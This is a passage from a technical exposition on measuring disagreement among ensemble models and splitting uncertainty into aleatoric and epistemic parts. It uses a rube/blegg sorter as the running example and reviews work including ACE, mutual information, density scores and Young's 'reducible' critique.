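Armstrong and Gorman later published an algorithm of this kind, which they describe as patent pending. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of the wrong mix. The engineer chooses the minimum share of unlabelled inputs on which the rival concepts should differ. Suppose the sorter has 100 unlabelled objects and the minimum is 10%. ACE finds the five objects most likely to be a rube according to the first head and a blegg according to the second, and the five most likely to be the reverse. It trains the heads to disagree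 more confidently about those ten and leaves the other 90 alone. The colour and shape rules incur no penalty if the batch contains at least five red eggs and five blue cubes, even if it contains many more.

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets while varying the share of conflicting inputs from 10% to 100%. With the limit at 10%, ACE did best when the true share was 10%. With the limit at 50%, it did best when the true share was 50% or more, but poorly below that. On the original Waterbirds, whose training set includes a few exceptions, ACE with the higher limit identified birds about as well as DivDis (92.8% against 91.0%) and backgrounds much better (90.7% against 72.9%), so its second head was closer to a real alternative concept.

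The limit is still a guess. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising it until the loss on held-out data jumps, but they use information about the right answers to decide how large a rise counts as a jump. They also warn that heads can learn to disagree over unrelated features while still fitting the training labels.

### Scoring the disagreement

Once there are several hypotheses, the scoring is simple. Suppose ten models each give a probability $p_m$ that the red egg is a rube, and their average is $\bar p$. Three scores are common:

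- The *vote split* counts how many models favour each label.
- The *variance* is the average of $(p_m-\bar p)^2$.
- The *average divergence* is the average of $D_{\text{KL}}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)$, which compares each model's label probabilities with the ensemble's.

For two groups of five, one at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the average is 0.5. Every model is 0.4 away from it, so the variance is $0.4^2=0.16$. Each model's divergence is $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.5)+0.1\log_2(0.1/0.5)$, or 0.53 bits. The other rows follow in the same way:

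| Ten models' probability of "rube" | Votes | Variance | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.90 | 10–0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five at 0.90, five at 0.10 | 5–5 | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| Five at 0.52, five at 0.48 | 5–5 | 0.0004 | 0.001 bits |
| Five at 0.99, five at 0.60 | 10–0 | 0.038 | 0.21 bits |

Votes are easy to explain but ignore how confident each model is. In the third row, the votes are evenly split although the models' probabilities are almost identical. In the fourth, the vote is unanimous although half the models are nearly certain and half are not. Variance and average divergence are both lower in the third row than in the fourth. Variance also works for numerical predictions, such as a weight or a steering angle, while average divergence extends more naturally to many classes.

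None of these scores shows who is right. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) makes this exact for majority votes between two labels:

$$E_{\text{vote}}=\bar E-D_{\text{good}}+D_{\text{bad}}$$

The ensemble's error rate equals its members' average error rate, minus their disagreement with the majority on inputs where the majority is right, plus their disagreement on inputs where it is wrong. An 8–2 vote alone doesn't show whether the majority is right.

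A score also depends on how the engineer obtained the models. Training pushes two DivDis heads apart regardless of how plausible the second rule is, so a 1–1 split on the red egg shows that a rival rule exists, but not that each rule has a 50% chance of being the intended one.

### Rules that are missing from the set

The disagreement score does not account for rules that are missing from the set of hypotheses. Suppose the trainer meant to sort by metal, with palladium for rubes and vanadium for bleggs, but the sorter's two heads have learned colour and shape. Both heads will confidently classify a red cube containing vanadium as a rube, so the disagreement score will be zero even though the label is wrong. Benoit and colleagues make the same point about choosing between hypotheses, noting that no amount of later labelling can select the right one if training never found it.

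An engineer can check whether an ensemble includes a rival hypothesis, but only if someone has already thought of that rival. For the sorter, this means making a few red eggs and vanadium cubes and running them through the ensemble. If the models all agree about the red eggs, the ensemble lacks either the colour rule or the shape rule, and its low disagreement scores on other red eggs don't show that those eggs are unambiguous. The engineer can then add the missing rule by hand or train a model on objects labelled by that rule.

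## Reading mutual information and the aleatoric–epistemic split

The average divergence from the previous section, which compares each model's label probabilities with the ensemble's, is better known as the *mutual information* between an input's label and the correct hypothesis. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes it as the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, but disputes the common view that such uncertainty is whatever more data would remove. Researchers usually report it beside a figure for *aleatoric uncertainty*, the uncertainty about the label that would remain if the correct hypothesis were known. Neither figure depends on how much training data lay near the input, though people often read them as if they did.

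### Splitting the entropy

The *entropy* of a prediction measures how uncertain it is:

$$H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$$

Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability. With two labels, it peaks at $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, when both are equally probable. Natural logarithms give entropy in *nats*, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

Suppose $M$ models have equal weight, model $m$ gives label $y$ the probability $p_m(y)$, and $\bar p(y)$ is the average over the models. The average divergence is

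$$I=\frac1M\sum_{m}\sum_y p_m(y)\ln\frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)}$$

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms. The terms with $\ln p_m(y)$ add up to minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In the terms with $\ln\bar p(y)$, averaging $p_m(y)$ over the models gives $\bar p(y)$, so they add up to the entropy of the averaged prediction. Rearranging gives the decomposition:

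$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{"aleatoric"}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{"epistemic"}}$$

With a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities of the hypotheses replace the equal weights.

Suppose five models classify three objects. The first is a 10 cm red cube, which all five have learned to label a rube. The second is a grey sphere, a common object that trainers label by tossing a coin. The third is a 10 cm red egg, which three models classify by colour and two by shape.

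| Object | Probability of "rube" | Total | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | all five 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Grey sphere | all five 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Red egg | three 0.99, two 0.01 | 0.674 | 0.056 | 0.618 |

The averaged prediction for the egg is 0.598, which has an entropy of 0.674. That is nearly as high as the sphere's, so total entropy hardly distinguishes the two. Mutual information does distinguish the egg, whose label depends on an unsettled rule, from the sphere, whose label is random.

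The figure of 0.618 nats is also the expected reduction in uncertainty about the intended rule once the trainer answers. If the five models are equally plausible, the colour rule has a 60% chance of being the intended one, and the entropy of that choice is 0.673 nats. An answer of "rube" would raise that chance to 99.3%, while "blegg" would raise the shape rule's chance to 98.5%. On average, 0.055 nats would remain, a reduction of 0.618. The label of a grey sphere would not reduce this uncertainty, because all five models predicted it equally well.

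### No term for density

The formula uses only the models' label probabilities at the given input. Suppose a 60 cm purple cylinder comes down the belt. Training did not constrain the models' predictions for such an object, and by chance three models give it a probability of 0.99 and two give it 0.01. Its mutual information is 0.618, the same as the red egg's. The mutual information is 0 for a 20 cm red cube that all five models confidently classify as a rube.

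Mutual information also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of labels or of the number of models, whichever is smaller. The sorter has two labels, so the red egg already scores 89% of the maximum, and a much stranger object could score only slightly higher. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, use a similar bound to argue that disagreement cannot track how far an input lies from the training data. They add that disagreement reflects conflict among the hypotheses in the ensemble and can't reveal missing ones, which is the same problem as with the vanadium cube.

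They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture in which a fifth of the images were house numbers. Mutual information was not systematically higher for the house numbers. When they discarded the most uncertain images to improve accuracy on the rest, ranking by mutual information worked worse than ranking by average entropy. But in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021), which also used ensembles of five networks and the same two datasets, mutual information separated the house numbers from the CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.972. Both experiments used the same formula, so the difference must come from how the networks happened to extrapolate.

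Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) conclude in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* that failing to detect novelty does not necessarily count against an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They point out that a linear classifier cannot be very uncertain about an input far from its boundary, even if that input is also far from the training data. They therefore checked their estimates against the spread of plausible models, which they could compute on small problems.

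### How one term came to cover three quantities

The decomposition entered machine learning in 2011, when Neil Houlsby and colleagues proposed it as a way to choose inputs whose labels would be informative about a model's parameters. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025), Yarin Gal and co-authors applied the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to its terms in 2016 and 2017. A widely used paper by Alex Kendall and Gal then added that epistemic uncertainty rises for inputs outside the training data and aleatoric uncertainty does not, but the formula does not guarantee this expected behavior on novel inputs.

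Other researchers took the expectation as the definition. Mukhoti and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as a quantity that is high for an input the model has never seen and falls once that input is added to the training set. Both mutual information and low density can behave this way. Bickford Smith and colleagues find that researchers use density, information and variance to define the same term.

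The confusion persists in current software. *probly* (2026) describes a library for uncertainty estimation in which the epistemic score for one method is the negative log density of an input's features. For another method, the library measures how close the features are to the nearest class centre and treats the result as total uncertainty. An engineer comparing "epistemic uncertainty" across two systems should first check which formula each one uses.

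### Where ambiguity falls when density is "epistemic"

The density-based method in that library is Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, from Mukhoti and colleagues. They train a single network with constraints intended to keep the features of different inputs apart, then fit a bell curve to the features of each class. The combined density of these curves is the epistemic score, with low density meaning high uncertainty. The aleatoric score is the entropy of the *softmax* output, the label probabilities that the network produces. The user may trust the softmax output, including any uncertainty it shows, only when the density is high.

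How this scheme classifies concept ambiguity depends on what the network has learned. If the network has learned only colour, the red egg has a high density and a softmax entropy of 0.056, so it counts as safe on both scores. If the features also preserve shape, the egg's density is low, and the scheme classifies it as epistemic uncertainty, along with the purple cylinder. If the network weighs colour and shape equally, the softmax entropy is 0.693. Unless the density is low enough to signal epistemic uncertainty, the scheme treats the egg like a grey sphere, although one answer from the trainer would probably resolve the ambiguity.

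Mukhoti and colleagues use "ambiguous" to describe a different kind of input. Their test set includes handwritten digits that people could reasonably read in two ways. These digits are equivalent to the grey spheres.

They also prove that softmax entropy can't replace disagreement. If an ensemble has much higher mutual information on one input than on another, but about the same total entropy, at least one member must have lower softmax entropy on the disputed input. The egg and the sphere have similar total entropy, but every network in the sorter's ensemble has a softmax entropy of 0.056 on the egg and 0.693 on the sphere. An engineer who deployed any one of these networks would see a confident answer about the egg.

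On standard benchmarks, the density score and the ensemble's mutual information perform almost identically. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, their AUROCs were 0.979 and 0.972 for house numbers, and both were 0.913 for CIFAR-100. This probably helps explain why people treat the two as interchangeable. But the benchmarks only test how well a score detects images from another dataset, and scores that agree on all of them can still differ on a red egg of ordinary size.

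### Conflict and ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, ask what properties a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and whether mutual information has them. They represent a learner's knowledge as a distribution over the unknown probability of a label. For a new kind of object, the distribution over the probability of "rube" might be uniform from 0 to 1, or it might put half its weight on exactly 0 and half on exactly 1.

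| Desired property | Does mutual information have it? |
|---|---|
| Never negative | Yes |
| Zero when only one probability is plausible | Yes |
| Highest when all probabilities are equally plausible | No: it is 0.28 bits there, and 1 bit for even odds between 0 and 1 |
| Rises when belief spreads out around the same average | Yes, although Wimmer and colleagues say no |
| Unchanged when belief moves along the scale with the same spread | No: it differs between the ranges 0.3–0.7 and 0.45–0.85 |

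The fourth row departs from their paper. Spreading belief out around the same average leaves the total entropy unchanged and lowers the average entropy, because entropy is concave, so mutual information must rise. Their counterexample doesn't test this property because the average moves from 0.70 to 0.50, and mutual information still rises, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. The failure in the last row is real but small. The exact values are 0.039 and 0.043 bits, but the paper gives 0.04 and 0.08.

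The third property is the important one, and it conflicts with the fourth. Moving all belief from the middle of the scale to its two ends spreads it out around the same average. No measure can rise with every such spread and also peak when belief is uniform, so the choice between the two properties depends on what the measure is for. Wimmer and colleagues want it to measure ignorance, and they conclude that mutual information measures divergence or conflict instead. They are right, but this is an advantage for detecting concept ambiguity, because the red egg is almost exactly a case of even odds between two confident answers.

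Their objection to adding the two parts together is harder to answer. For a learner that has never seen a grey sphere, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty would both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, subtraction leaves zero for the aleatoric part, even though the trainers toss a coin to choose the label. In practice, the average entropy is only the learner's current estimate of how random the labels are, and it is poor when the learner has little relevant data.

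Experiments with ensembles of ten and with Laplace approximations varied the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images. The randomness of the labels stayed the same, but in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew. Other experiments made the data noisier by lowering the resolution of the images. Accuracy collapsed at resolutions such as 3 by 3 pixels, while the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low. When networks trained on rectangles were shown irregular polygons, both estimates rose with the ensemble but almost only the epistemic one rose with the Laplace approximation, so an engineer reading the split would have diagnosed the same polygons differently depending on the method.

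### Two words for too many quantities

Bickford Smith and colleagues think the problem is having only two terms. They find that researchers use "aleatoric uncertainty" to mean the average entropy of a model's predictions, the variability of labels in the training data, the variability of labels in the test data, or the entropy that would remain after unlimited training. These quantities can differ widely. If all five models wrongly give grey spheres a 99% chance of being rubes, the average entropy is 0.056, while the entropy of the trainers' labels is 0.693.

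"Epistemic uncertainty" has the same problem. It can mean uncertainty about a network's weights, which may not affect its predictions because different weights can compute the same function. It can also mean mutual information, or it can mean the drop in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that mutual information is an estimate of that drop and is often inaccurate.

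The learner that considers every share of rubes among grey spheres equally plausible has a mutual information of 0.193 nats. This is the correct average, over everything the learner considers possible, of how much unlimited labels would reduce its entropy. But the actual reduction would be 0.693 nats if all the spheres turn out to be rubes and zero if the trainers toss a coin for each label, so the estimate is wrong in both cases.

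The same paper gives a good defence of using mutual information anyway. In several active-learning experiments, where a learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, mutual information led to more accurate models than total entropy did, even though total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run drop. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that mutual information works because it tracks how much the next label would reveal about the parameters. In their small simulations, it was closer to that short-run quantity than to the long-run drop.

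According to Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Sale and colleagues defend the two-way split and blame its alleged failures on particular mathematical frameworks. This dispute matters little to somebody building a detector, because the red egg's 0.618 measures disagreement among five named models however epistemic uncertainty is best defined.

### What a small ensemble cannot express

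Some combinations of the two estimates are impossible for a small ensemble. If five fully confident models choose between two labels, the vote must be 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so mutual information can only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673. For a value in between, at least one model must be less than fully confident, which raises the average entropy.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) maps these gaps. With $N$ models, the gaps occur only where the average entropy is at most $\ln 2/N$, which is 0.139 for five models. The paper proves the shape of the boundary for two labels and conjectures it for more.

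When total uncertainty is near zero, mutual information must be smaller than average entropy. Suppose four models are certain that a cube is a rube and the fifth gives that label a probability of 90%. The average entropy is then 0.065 nats and the mutual information only 0.033 nats, even though all the uncertainty comes from one model differing from the rest. With five models and two labels, mutual information (the epistemic part) is always smaller than average entropy when the total is below about 0.26 nats.

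Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, so more of their predictions fall in this corner. Christensen and colleagues trained networks with between 4 million and 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As the networks grew, both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates shrank, and the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20%, while detection of image classes held out of training improved. They suggest the boundary as one of several causes. Another proposed cause is that a large network already averages over many smaller ones internally, so separate networks disagree less. Either way, a lower epistemic estimate from a larger model is not evidence that the training data have become less ambiguous.

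A confident ensemble can still flag the red egg despite the boundary, since a 3–2 vote gives 0.673. The greater danger is still that none of the networks will learn one of the rules. If only 2% of training runs produce the shape rule, all five networks will miss it about 90% of the time.

Small ensembles also underestimate mutual information on average. Suppose half of all training runs produce a confident colour rule and half a confident shape rule, so that the true value for the red egg is 0.693. The average estimate would be 0.347 with two networks and 0.577 with five. Christensen and colleagues reduce this bias with the *jackknife*, which recomputes the total entropy with each model left out in turn and extrapolates from the change. The correction can overshoot. For a 3–2 vote, it raises the estimate from 0.673 to 0.802, above the two-label maximum of 0.693. It is therefore better suited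 to comparing averages across ensembles of different sizes than to scoring a single egg.

### Other measures

In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) review two of several alternatives that compare the models in pairs. The *expected pairwise Kullback–Leibler divergence* averages $D_{\text{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,p_j)$ over all pairs of models. The *expected pairwise Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares both members of each pair with their midpoint, which keeps the result bounded. Grünefeld and colleagues prefer variance, which has its own decomposition. For the red egg, the total variance $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ is 0.240, of which 0.010 is the average variance within each model's prediction and 0.230 is disagreement between models.

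All four measures are zero when the models agree. They differ in how they respond when the same 3–2 split becomes more confident:

| Measure of disagreement | Models at 0.99 and 0.01 | Models at 0.999 and 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.618 | 0.665 |
| Variance | 0.230 | 0.239 |
| Pairwise Jensen–Shannon | 0.306 | 0.329 |
| Pairwise Kullback–Leibler | 2.16 | 3.31 |

Pairwise Kullback–Leibler divergence is the most sensitive and the least stable, because one model that gives a label almost no probability can dominate the average. Gillis and Trappenberg don't claim that any of these measures detects unfamiliar inputs best, and say that engineers must test them to find out. Grünefeld and colleagues write that the variance decomposition avoids the objections of Wimmer and colleagues. It does pass the test of moving belief along the scale. But variance, too, is higher when belief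 splits equally between the values 0 and 1 (0.25) than when it spreads uniformly from 0 to 1 (0.083), so anyone who wants a measure of ignorance will object to it for the same reason.

Bickford Smith and colleagues would base the choice of measure on the decision. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This gives variance if the loss is squared error, and entropy if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. If the sorter's loss is 1 for each object in the wrong bin, its uncertainty about the red egg is 0.402, the chance that "rube" is wrong.

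Alamri and colleagues extend this approach, deriving mutual information and variance each as the measure of disagreement for a particular loss. Their decomposition also has a term for the gap between the model and reality, which accounts for all of the error on the vanadium cube but which nobody can compute from predictions alone.

None of these measures includes the input density. Aldomà and colleagues propose adding it as a third kind of uncertainty, about whether the input belongs to the training domain, and multiplying it by the prediction to get $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. In their CIFAR-10 test, this product ranked images better than the label probability alone, but they used the true input density, which no deployed system has. They also concede that the product does not show which source of uncertainty is responsible. For example, with density based on size in centimetres, the 10 cm red egg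 gets $0.399\times0.598$, or 0.24. An 11 cm red cube gets $0.242\times0.99$, also 0.24, although there is no reason to doubt that it is a rube. Reporting the mutual information separately distinguishes them, since it is 0.618 for the egg and 0 for the cube.

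## Working out whether more of the same data would help

The five models that split three to two over the red egg gave it a mutual information of 0.618 nats. Engineers often call this kind of uncertainty "reducible" and respond by collecting more training data. That won't help with the red egg if the new data come from the same belt.

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Robin Young uses this problem to prove that a common definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts its usual measure, mutual information. The definition comes from Kendall and Gal, who described epistemic uncertainty as what "can be explained away given enough data".

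### A hidden bit that training never reveals

Young's example has two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Before any data arrive, a fair coin sets a hidden bit $J$ to 0 or 1. Every training input is $X=0$, and its label is a fresh coin toss unrelated to $J$. At $X=1$, the label always equals $J$. The learner knows all of this except the value of $J$, and must predict the label at $X=1$.

Any particular sequence of $n$ training labels has probability $2^{-n}$, whether $J$ is 0 or 1. By Bayes' rule, the learner's belief about $J$ therefore stays at 50–50 however large $n$ becomes. Its prediction at $X=1$ is also 50–50, which has an entropy of $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats. Somebody who knew $J$ would have no uncertainty about that label, so the aleatoric term is zero. Writing $D_n$ for the training data and $Y_\star$ for the unknown label at $X=1$,

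$$I(J;Y_\star\mid D_n)=\log 2-0=\log 2\quad\text{for every } n.$$

A single label at $X=1$ reveals $J$, and the mutual information drops to zero.

The measure counts all the uncertainty at $X=1$ as epistemic, but no amount of training data removes it, so by definition none of it is epistemic. It would then have to be aleatoric, but the aleatoric term is zero, so no classification satisfies both the measure and the definition.

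In the conveyor belt example, the hidden bit is whether the trainer chose colour or shape. The labels of ordinary cubes and eggs aren't random, but both rules predict them equally well, so another 10,000 of these labels would leave the odds between the rules at 3 to 2 and the red egg's mutual information at 0.618. If the trainer labels one red egg, the mutual information for the next red egg falls to 0.041 on average.

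The rules have to match exactly, though. Suppose the shape models were only 98.9% confident about ordinary objects, against 99% for the colour models. Each ordinary label would then favour the colour rule by a factor of 0.99/0.989, or about 1.001, and 10,000 labels would multiply the odds by more than 24,000. A Bayesian learner would become almost certain of the colour rule, and the red egg's mutual information would nearly vanish, even though nobody had labelled a red egg. The drop would come from the small difference in confidence between the models, not from evidence about what the trainer meant.

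### Reducible by which data?

Young's solution is to stop calling uncertainty reducible or irreducible in itself. It is reducible relative to an *acquisition class*, a set of permitted ways to collect data. Let $U$ be the current mutual information at an input. Let $U_{\text{same}}$ be the lowest value that unlimited further draws from the training distribution could bring it to, and $U_{\text{wider}}$ the lowest value under a wider class, such as one that allows the engineer to paint an egg red and ask about it. Epistemic uncertainty then splits in two, which makes three kinds with aleatoric uncertainty:

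- *Sample-reducible* uncertainty, $U-U_{\text{same}}$, disappears with more of the same data.
- *Mechanism-reducible* uncertainty, $U_{\text{same}}-U_{\text{wider}}$, disappears only with data from elsewhere.

Between the red egg and the grey spheres with coin-toss labels, the sorter can meet all three kinds, here in nats:

| Object and state of knowledge | Aleatoric | Sample-reducible | Mechanism-reducible |
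|---|---|---|---|
| Grey sphere, when the sorter knows about the coin | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey sphere, when every share of rubes seems equally plausible | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0 |
| Red egg, when only the colour and shape rules are possible and equally plausible | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

The total is 0.693 in every row, while mutual information is zero in the top row and positive in the other two. Labelling more objects from the belt would help with the grey sphere but not with the red egg, and mutual information doesn't show this difference. Some uncertainty may remain even with the wider class. For example, painting an egg red won't help if the trainer has left and nobody else knows which rule was meant.

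Changing the model can also reduce uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues used a model limited to straight boundaries to fit data with a curved boundary. Even with unlimited data, the model would have remained more uncertain than the true label probabilities warranted. A sufficiently large neural network removed this excess uncertainty, which an engineer could easily mistake for noise in the labels.

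Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows that uncertainty about a network's weights can remain even when unlimited data determine every prediction. For example, if a prediction depends only on the product of two weights, no amount of data can distinguish weights of 2 and 3 from weights of 1 and 6.

### Did "reducible" ever mean more of the same?

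One objection is that researchers only ever meant "reducible by some data", as several had written before Young. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, define epistemic uncertainty as reducible but say that what counts as reducible depends on the setting, since measuring an extra feature can separate two classes that used to overlap. With the setting fixed, they expect a good learner to find the best hypothesis as the data grow. But on the belt, the colour and shape rules tie for best because neither makes any errors, so more of the same data would not help choose between them.

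Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, call uncertainty epistemic if an experiment can reduce it, so the classification depends on which experiments are available. For a chatbot, asking the user what a vague request means counts as an experiment. Bickford Smith and colleagues similarly define reducible uncertainty relative to a policy for gathering data. They note that the choice of policy eventually stops mattering only under strict conditions, including that the samples come to cover the whole input space densely. Samples from the belt don't meet that condition, because it never carries a red egg.

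Young replies that this objection gives up the original definition and accepts the three-way division. Young finds the literal definition built into working systems, though few people would defend it if asked. Some active-learning systems respond to inputs with high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more samples from the usual source. Researchers validate uncertainty estimates by showing that they shrink as the training set grows, and at least one widely used method builds this shrinkage into its formula.

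This is a good answer where the systems do work that way. It also makes the result narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the proof counts against a practice more than a belief. Young claims only to have proved that the definition and the measure conflict, not to have been the first to notice that the source of uncertainty differs from its reducibility.

### When red eggs are rare but not absent

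The contradiction is exact only if the training distribution never produces the disputed input. Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of the objects on the belt are red eggs, and the trainer always labels them by the intended rule. One such label settles the question, and the chance that $n$ objects include none is $(1-\eta)^n$. If the two rules start out equally plausible, the expected mutual information is therefore

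$$(1-\eta)^n\log 2.$$

This goes to zero for any positive $\eta$, so the textbook definition is correct in the limit. But the number of objects needed grows as $1/\eta$. With one red egg in 100,000 objects, another 10,000 objects lower the expected figure only from 0.693 to 0.627, and it takes about 300,000 objects to have a 95% chance of getting at least one red egg. With one in a million, it takes about three million.

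Young proves a version that allows for labelling errors. If the trainer mislabels a red egg with probability $\varepsilon$, the mutual information stays above a quarter of its starting value as long as $n\eta(1-2\varepsilon)^2\le\tfrac12$. With 10% errors and one red egg in 100,000 objects, this holds for the first 78,000 objects.

Asking about red eggs directly is much faster. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the mutual information starts at 0.368 nats, falls to 0.146 on average after one label and is at most about 0.006 after ten. These figures assume that the errors are independent, so the engineer won't get the same benefit from a trainer who repeats the same mistake.

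### What one observation is worth

Young also gives an exact formula for how much any new observation $Z$ reduces the epistemic uncertainty about a target label $Y_\star$. With $D$ for the existing data and every term averaged over possible outcomes, it is

$$I(J;Y_\star\mid D)-I(J;Y_\star\mid D,Z)=I(J;Z\mid D)-I(J;Z\mid Y_\star,D).$$

The reduction equals the information the observation gives the learner about the correct hypothesis, minus the information it would still give if the learner already knew the target label. The proof writes the total information that $Z$ and $Y_\star$ give about $J$ as a sum in two ways, once with $Z$ first and once with $Y_\star$ first, then equates the two sums and rearranges.

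The subtraction matters because an observation can be informative about the rule but useless for the target. Suppose the sorter assigns equal probability to four rules: colour, shape, "both" (a rube must be red and a cube) and "either" (red or a cube is enough). The label of a blue cube would rule out two of them, giving $\log 2$ of information about the rule. If the label is "rube", the shape and "either" rules remain; if it is "blegg", the colour and "both" rules remain. In each case the remaining rules disagree about the red egg, so the blue cube's value for the red egg is $\log 2-\log 2=0$. If colour and shape were the only candidates, the blue cube's label would settle the red egg's, and the value would be $\log 2-0=\log 2$.

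For another ordinary red cube, both terms are zero. Young also shows that more of the same data can increase the epistemic term. In the example, a learner takes noisy measurements of an unknown smooth curve between −3 and 3. The hidden bit determines whether the curve is stretched vertically outside that range, by 25% at the point 4. Measurements inside the range give no information about the stretching, but they help the learner extrapolate the curve. If its unstretched height at 4 is probably about 2, the rival predictions are about 2 and 2.5, which are easier to tell apart than two vague guesses. In Young's simulation, the mutual information at 4 rose from 0.0115 nats with two measurements to 0.0145 with 32.

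Young calls such data "strictly harmful", which is misleading, because a Bayesian learner's total uncertainty about a label can't increase on average when it gets more data. If anything, the measurements improved the prediction at 4, and a larger share of the remaining uncertainty was about the stretching.

The increase also depends on how much $J$ specifies. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that if labels are independent once the hypothesis is known, new data never raise mutual information on average. The expected reduction equals the information that the new label carries about the target label. The theorem does not apply to Young's curve because $J$ specifies only the stretching, so labels at nearby points remain dependent on each other through the unknown curve. The sorter's rules specify every label probability, so the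 theorem applies, and another ordinary cube has exactly zero effect on the red egg.

### How an ensemble can lose the signal

A learner that knows the possible values of $J$ can compute mutual information exactly. In practice, engineers estimate it from an ensemble, and Young describes two ways that estimate can go wrong.

To study *collapse*, Young used the two-input example with 10% label noise at $X=1$, so the true mutual information was 0.368 nats throughout. The experiment trained ensembles of eight small networks on a stream of separate tasks, each with its own hidden bit. For each task, a network received 12 uninformative coin tosses and learned to predict the label at $X=1$. The ensemble's estimate of the mutual information averaged 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 nats after 30,000.

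The hidden bit was 1 in half of the tasks, so every network learned to predict 50%, the best single prediction. For the ensemble to report the true value, half of its networks would have had to predict 90% and the other half 10%. The trained ensemble got the total uncertainty right, at 0.693 nats, but assigned almost all of it to the aleatoric part. A calibration check wouldn't reveal the problem, because labels given a 50% probability do occur half the time.

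Young proves that this happens under three assumptions. There must be a unique best prediction that the networks can express. Training must bring almost every random seed to that prediction. The disagreement score must be bounded and continuous, and zero when all the predictions are identical. These assumptions suit systems trained across many tasks, such as a sorter that had worked for thousands of trainers and learned how each one labelled a red egg. A sorter with one trainer and no red eggs in its data doesn't meet them, because nothing in that data makes one prediction for a red egg better than another.

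In that situation, disagreement can depend on how the engineer initialised the networks. Suppose a linear sorter codes red as 1 and blue as −1, cube as 1 and egg as −1, and predicts $w_1\times\text{colour}+w_2\times\text{shape}$. It is trained to output 1 for rubes and −1 for bleggs. Fitting both kinds of object requires only that $w_1+w_2=1$. The prediction for a red egg is $w_1-w_2$, which gradient descent never changes. If the initial weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the ensemble's predictions for the red egg have variance $2\alpha^2$, so the engineer can make the disagreement as large or small as they like by changing $\alpha$.

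In general, the ensemble's variance at an input $x_\star$ is $\alpha^2\lVert P_Nx_\star\rVert^2$, where $P_N$ keeps only the part of the input that the training data leave unconstrained. If the true weights came from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$ in every direction, the correct variance would be $\tau^2\lVert P_Nx_\star\rVert^2$. Young tested the ensemble formula with 60 features and 20 training examples, and it matched ensembles of 256 linear models with a median error of 1.9%. The ensembles' variance was correct only when $\alpha$ equaled $\tau$.

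In the linear case, ensemble disagreement still ranks inputs correctly, because the ensemble's variance is wrong by the same factor, $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, for every input. The ensemble gives the red egg a positive variance and the red cube none, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Young's conclusion that disagreement reflects the training procedure and not the epistemic term is therefore too strong for this case. However, the engineer can't interpret the size of the variance or reuse a threshold on an ensemble with a different initialisation.

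### A test that can only rule things out

If training data say nothing at all about $J$, the epistemic term can't fall as the training set grows. Young uses this as a test, in which a clear fall shows that more of the same data does help:

1. Choose a small and a large training-set size, and simulate many training sets of each.
2. Compute the exact mutual information at the disputed input for each set, and average the results for each size.
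3. Conclude that the data are informative if the average falls by more than a threshold, which allows for chance variation in the simulations.

The threshold is 0.021 nats with two hypotheses, 8,000 simulated sets of each size and a 5% limit on false conclusions. Young compared sets of 2 and 24 measurements. The method found no fall in any of the ten tests on curves whose stretching was invisible in the training range. It found a fall in all ten tests where the hidden bit changed the scale of the whole curve, which made the bit's effect visible in training. The average fall in those tests was 0.036 nats.

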